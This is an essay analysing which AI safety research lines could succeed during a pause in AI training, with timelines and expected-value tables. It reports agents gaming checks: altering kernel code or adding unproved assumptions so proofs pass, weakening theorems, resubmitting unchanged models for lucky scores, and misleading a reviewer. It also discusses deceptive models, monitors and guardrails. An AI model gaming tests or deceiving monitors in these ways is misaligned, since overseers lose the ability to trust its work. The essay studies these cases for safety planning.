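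If all training stops today, AI tools stop improving but researchers keep working. Each year of pause delays the danger by a year but the project by only half a year, because a year of modelling with today's tools saves half a year of work with the faster tools later. The project therefore gains half a year on the danger for each year of pause, and a pause of 1.3 years is just long enough for it to finish in time.

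More generally, if later tools would do the remaining work *b* times as fast as the frozen ones, each year of pause gains 1/*b* years. With tools ten times as fast, that is about five weeks. If AI can't speed up the work at all, for example because operators must watch a grid through all four seasons, the pause gains the full year. A pause with frozen tools is therefore most valuable for trials and measurements, and researchers should start these early. The calculation assumes that AI progress restarts at its old pace. If an overhang made it restart faster, the gain would be smaller.

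It is also a reason to start a pause late, as the Open Agency Architecture would, because better tools would be available by then. But waiting means relying on more capable models, which may be harder to control.

### Three designs for a pause

A pause would disrupt proof work least if it stopped new training but kept present models in use. If such a pause lasted throughout the example project, the project would take 4.3 years, or possibly less, because tools can improve without new models. Gloeckle and colleagues expect large savings "without the need for better models". In the experiments on CompCert, GPT-6 Astra completed 106 full versions of the compiler and its proof in Lean but 40 in Rocq, with the same running time. There was only one trial in each system, which is too few to tell how much of the difference came from Lean itself.

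Better organisation of the agents helped too. In the xv6 project, one agent was stuck for about two days on a difficult part of the file system. The researchers had two other agents criticise its design over several hours, and it then finished the proofs in about two hours. They used their most capable model to direct large changes and found weaker models adequate for individual proofs.

Small specialised models might be able to improve even during a strict stop. Zhang and colleagues used about 200,000 examples to train a model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on seL4. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. If every example had 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the 10²² above which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval. A ban on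 all training would rule out even this, though.

A pause in training would still leave AI agents with their present weaknesses, including poor judgement about abstractions and concurrent programs. People would have to make up for these weaknesses, and few people can. Some pauses would also halt more than training. OpenAI's September pause, for example, interrupted internal use of its frontier models.

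The second design, a ceiling that rises in steps, would let better models help later. If they double the speed of modelling and experiment after two years instead of after one, the example project takes 3.15 years, more than a year less than with frozen tools. But a model better at finding abstractions for a file system will probably also be better at AI research. At each step, the parties would have to judge whether the gain for safety work was worth the added danger.

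Under a rising ceiling, researchers would also have to check whether each new generation of models was still trustworthy enough to use. Ammann leaves open whether models will stay steerable through 2030. If training stopped now, researchers in 2030 would still be using models whose faults they knew.

Proof checkers reduce this dependence on trust but do not remove it. During work on xv6, one agent changed the kernel's code to make a proof succeed, but the change was caught because agents could not alter the official code. Another attempt added an unproved assumption, which was caught by an automatic report listing every assumption. A subtly wrong specification is much harder to catch. A deceptive model could deliberately weaken a theorem, as the agents in the CompCert port did without any apparent intent, and choose a less obvious change than replacing it with "True". Ammann's question therefore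 matters much more for the specifications and world models that AI helps to write than for the proofs.

The third design cuts the total computing power available for AI, which limits the use of models as well as their training. This could seriously slow proof work. The recorded xv6 sessions processed about 174 billion tokens of input, most of it text the agents had already read. If the cut left researchers with a tenth of their computing power and proof slowed in proportion, the twentyfold gain would shrink to twofold, and the example project would take seven years instead of 4.3.

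An exemption for safety research would avoid most of this loss, and one of Plan A's authors thinks it would greatly improve the odds of a good outcome. The exempted research need not take much computing power. The proof of the Poincaré conjecture cost $25,000 in subscriptions and servers, so a thousand projects of that size would cost $25 million. Even if the true cost of the computing were ten times higher, the total would be about 0.3 per cent of what Anthropic raised when it went public.

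Enforcing the exemption would be harder than paying for it, because the coding agents that write proofs can also write software for training AI. A better way to organise thousands of these agents would help with both tasks. Inspectors could check a finished proof in hours, but they would need records of the agents' work to find out what else the exempted computers had done.

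## What each line of research could deliver in two, ten and thirty years

Nobody can know in advance how long a pause will last, so anyone planning research for one has to ask what would be usable after two years, after ten, and only after several decades. A few projects have published schedules. For the rest, the timings here are judgements based on how much of the work AI can speed up and how much has to wait for trials, measurements or new ideas.

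### Results within about two years

Verified components have the clearest schedule. Ammann expects demonstrations by the end of 2027, starting with cybersecurity. AI models can already write many of the proofs. After a pause ended, a verified firewall would stay in service, and anyone could keep using the toolkit that ARIA plans to release as open source.

An agreement needs equipment to check whether its members comply. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors would first check whether chips are running an existing model or training a new one. The parties would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do this, and inspectors would have continuous physical access until those were ready. Better mechanisms would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. The draft would also forbid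 anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored building.

Running a model can be hard to distinguish from training it. In reinforcement learning, a company runs a model many times and then trains it on the results, so most of the activity can look like ordinary use. According to Astral Codex Ten, engineers would need one or two years to prepare equipment for monitoring data centres. Chips that resist a determined government may take longer, though that is a judgement. One of ARIA's smaller grants supports a project on hardware-level verification at the universities of Manchester and Birmingham.

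Compliance hardware can also give other research more time. An agreement with a constant 6.7 per cent risk of collapse each year has an 18 per cent chance of lasting 25 years. If reliable devices cut the yearly risk to 4 per cent, that chance would double to 36 per cent. The devices may achieve less, because monitoring cannot give a government a reason to stay in the agreement. Engineers need little help from frontier AI to build them, but they have to start before the pause. If the agreement collapses, the designs will still be available for the next one.

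### Automated repair of existing models

Researchers can also test existing models for bad behaviour and train it away. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with minimal human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a much broader test, run at Anthropic in August. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures, including deception, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests, in small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

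For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the score with the others. The agents were not allowed to use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and an AI monitor read their code to enforce these rules.

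Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved,

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 90, 90 and 10 per cent on three benchmarks scores only 43 per cent overall, while one that achieves 60 per cent on all three scores 60. The agents therefore had to improve the behaviour generally. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

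For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also helped in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that tests a model in adversarial conversations.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the people 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as direct, because the people could not revise their ideas after a trial and the agents' result was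 the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky measurements.

The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 became a reported method.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the repaired model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

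These results justify placing the repair of known, measurable failures within two years, though this is still a judgement. Existing frontier models are enough to run the agents, and the training the agents do is tiny. A single chip at full theoretical speed performs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations in 30 minutes, roughly a five-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval. Repaired models and new tests would remain useful after a pause, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

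### Alignment research without a benchmark

Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on these because each experiment takes longer. If the agents made 150 attempts, five at a time, and each took three days, the search would last 90 days, which still fits easily into a short pause. Judging research on failures that no benchmark measures is much harder.

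*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps people to show that the next is safe. The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new AI is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own. People have to infer this from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, because they cannot safely give the AI a chance to cause a disaster and see what it does.

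They also have to combine results that may share a flaw. Suppose each of five tests has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But if half of each test's chance of missing it comes from a flawed assumption that all five share, they all miss it at least one time in 20.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents built from the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may add little independent evidence. Teamwork may cause further problems, since Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

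In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes, but it could take a catastrophe to expose a mistaken assessment of a very capable AI. Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to train agents on tasks people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks people cannot check. The other is to divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check. They think both have serious unsolved problems and give no date for either.

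Placing AI-assisted alignment research at around ten years is therefore a judgement. Plan A would give it about that long. A longer pause would leave more time for checking, and researchers could use existing models throughout, but they lack a way to detect errors, and the pause itself would not provide one.

Interpretability could provide some of the evidence by showing why a model acts as it does. Researchers can already connect some features inside a model with particular inputs or outputs, but they don't understand most of what happens in between. A reliable account of a frontier model's goals might take around ten years, though that estimate is again a judgement. The work requires access to existing models but no new training runs. A detector for one kind of lie would be useful immediately, although it might fail on a model with a different design.

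Domain gatekeepers could also take around ten years. This estimate is a judgement, because ARIA's current plan gives no date for any particular field. A simple gatekeeper might arrive sooner, but each new field requires its own model and trials. If the pause ends before a gatekeeper for a power grid is finished, the operators can still use the model of the grid for planning.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, an AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Today's language models first learn to imitate what people write, then to give answers people approve of. Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose, such as preserving itself.

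Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would label most sentences as things somebody said, and a much smaller number, such as proved theorems and program outputs, as facts. The model would have to find the best explanation for everything it read. If many people wrote that the Earth was flat, the best explanation might be that they shared a false belief. Users could then ask the model what is true, not just what a person would say.

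The safety argument rests on a property called consequence invariance. The training rewards the model for explaining past data and never for what happens after it answers, so the model has no incentive to influence people. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument that such training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system if certain conditions hold. Serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and the training penalises the probability errors these would involve. LawZero does not call this an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

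The model could serve as a guardrail for other AIs by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and how uncertain that estimate is. If society accepts a risk of 1 per cent and the model estimates 0.4 per cent, but with a range that extends to 3 per cent, a cautious guardrail would block the action. A gatekeeper that requires proofs needs a world model that people can check, whereas this guardrail relies on a learned estimate. The guardrail is therefore much easier to build for the open world, but an honest estimate can still be wrong about a new molecule or a persuasive message.

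Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that the method was not "something that's going to take a decade". Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models and that its staff could grow from about 40 to 100 within a year. Canada and Germany have since provided 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero is now scheduled to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

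Those products may not have the mathematical guarantee, which applies only to models trained from scratch by the new method. Bengio expects a full-scale model to cost billions of dollars. In the meantime, he wants to train small ones from scratch and retrain larger existing models, which would lack the guarantee. He hopes to show that honesty improves while ability stays the same. Ability is hard to measure, however. He found that most open models' benchmark scores fall after a little retraining on anything, probably because their developers had trained them for the tests.

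On LawZero's own schedule, a guardrail for existing models could be ready during a short pause. A frontier-scale version with the guarantee, and agents built on it, might take around ten years, though this is a judgement that Bengio would probably consider too cautious. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. Critics fear that LawZero will always be behind because frontier models improve quickly and are expensive to match, but a pause would give it time to catch up.

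The same pause might prevent LawZero from training the model it needs. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could approve a run of that size, but a frontier-scale run would exceed the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and need an exemption. If the pause ended before LawZero could train that larger model, LawZero would still have its small models and evidence about whether the method works.

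### Research that needs decades

No one has published a schedule for building general gatekeepers, so the thirty-year figure is a judgement. Better AI would help greatly with the modelling, so a halt on training would slow this work more than most other lines of research. An attempt that failed to produce a general gatekeeper could still produce gatekeepers for particular fields.

Mathematical theories of agency and learning aim to explain, before anyone trains an AI, what goals it will develop or how it will behave. ARIA's small grants support Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Daniel Murfet's work on singular learning theory. Kosoy's agenda seeks a general theory of agents that learn, and includes the infra-Bayesian mathematics in Dalrymple's early plan. Murfet's work uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. People can do most of this research without frontier AI, though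 AI can now help with proofs. The estimate of decades is again a judgement, because progress depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Theorems proved during a pause would remain true afterwards, but they may not apply to the systems that companies then build.

Human enhancement, PauseAI's fallback, might produce people who can solve problems no one has solved so far. If the method changes embryos, scientists would have to develop and test it, and the first people enhanced would then need about 20 years to grow up and train as researchers. Enhancing adults could be quicker if anyone found a way to do it. Placing enhancement at thirty years is a judgement, but AI cannot shorten childhood. If a pause ended after 15 years, the first enhanced children would not yet be researchers.

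### What unfinished work is worth

Suppose three projects begin on the first day of a pause and need 2, 8 and 25 years. At a constant risk of collapse, the chances that the pause lasts until they are complete are 87, 57 and 18 per cent respectively. Suppose the finished results are worth 10, 18 and 40 points, where a point is some fixed reduction in risk. If an unfinished project is worth nothing, each project's expected value is its points multiplied by its chance of completion.

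But some projects produce useful results along the way. If the value builds up steadily, a project of T years delivers an expected share

(1 − S(T)) / (λT)

of its total value, where S(T) is the chance that the pause lasts T years and λ = ln 2 / 10. The shares are 93, 77 and 48 per cent.

| Project | Value when finished | Expected value if unfinished work is worthless | Expected value if results build up steadily |
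|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| 8 years | 18 | 10.3 | 13.8 |
| 25 years | 40 | 7.1 | 19.0 |

Counting partial results moves the longest project from last place to first. If the eight-year project were worthless until finished, the longest project would overtake it even with only 28 per cent of its own value building up steadily. The points are invented, but partial results make a large difference to any project likely to outlast the pause.

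Long projects differ greatly in how much they deliver before they are finished. A general gatekeeper built one field at a time could produce benefits throughout, whereas a theory might have no practical use until somebody proved its central theorem. Changing embryos would produce nothing for two decades. An unfinished safety assessment could do harm if a government treated it as a reason to restart AI development. Planners can make early benefits more likely by choosing intermediate results that are useful in themselves, such as a verified model of one part of the power grid.

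Work can also continue after a pause ends. If companies then needed two years to build a dangerous system, the chances of finishing in time would rise to 100, 66 and 20 per cent, which helps the short projects most.

### Long projects and projects that need no pause

Long projects can be worth funding even if they will probably not finish in time, because they can be cheap. ARIA's 15 small grants cost at most £7.5 million in total, about an eighth of the budget for its main programme. A shortage of people may limit the work more than a shortage of money, since very few people understand some of these theories, but funding can also pay to train more.

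Starting early also helps. If researchers begin a 25-year project ten years before the pause, the pause needs to last only 15 years. The chance of that is 35 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a pause of 25 years. Researchers can also work out what needs proving while they wait for AI models good enough to help with the proofs.

A pause may also last much longer than expected. In the earlier example of falling risk, a pause has a 39 per cent chance of lasting 25 years, and the longest of the three projects would have the highest expected value even if unfinished work were worthless. If the risk instead rises as the agreement ages, the chance of lasting 25 years is only about 1 per cent.

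The strongest objection to relying on any of these figures is that there may be no pause. Five of Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to be adopted. If the chance of a long pause is 10 per cent, a project that is useful only during one loses nine-tenths of its expected value. The 25-year project would fall from 19 points to 1.9, even with steady results. A two-year project that works just as well without a pause would keep its full 10 points, provided dangerous systems are more than two years away.

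Verified software and repairs to existing models would be useful with or without a pause. Operators of water systems, for example, need protection from attackers whether or not companies are training new models. Much of the value of compliance hardware depends on an agreement, but having the hardware ready could make an agreement easier to reach. Ammann has argued for an "anytime" portfolio, which would have the best available safety methods ready whenever people needed them. That favours spending most of the early money on tools that are useful in every case, and keeping a small share for long projects that can publish useful results as they go.

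The table gives the shortest pause in which each line of research could plausibly produce its main result.

| Research | Pause length | Basis | Frontier AI needed | What remains if the pause ends early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified components | Up to 2 years | Ammann's target of demonstrations by the end of 2027 | Existing models | Secure software and open-source tools |
| Compliance hardware | Up to 2 years, with preparation beforehand | Estimate in Astral Codex Ten; judgement for tamper-resistant chips | Little | Designs for a later agreement |
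| Tests and repairs for known failures | Up to 2 years | Judgement, from the results of Chen and colleagues | Existing models | Better tests and repaired models |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail for existing models | Up to 2 years | LawZero's plan for products in 2027, reported by Be Giant | Existing models, with retraining | A working filter without the full guarantee |
| Scientist AI trained from scratch at full scale | Around 10 years | Judgement; Bengio expects less | A new frontier-scale training run | Small models and evidence about the method |
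| Domain gatekeepers | Around 10 years | Judgement | Existing models; better ones would help | Models of particular fields |
| Interpretability | Around 10 years | Judgement | Access to existing models | Detectors for some kinds of behaviour |
| AI-assisted alignment research | Around 10 years | Judgement | Existing models; better ones bring more risk | Tested methods, but possibly false confidence |
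| General gatekeepers | Decades, if possible at all | Judgement | Probably much better models | Gatekeepers for some fields |
| Theories of agency and learning | Decades | Judgement | Little | Theorems that may or may not apply |
| Human enhancement | Decades | Judgement | Little | Possibly nothing for 20 years |
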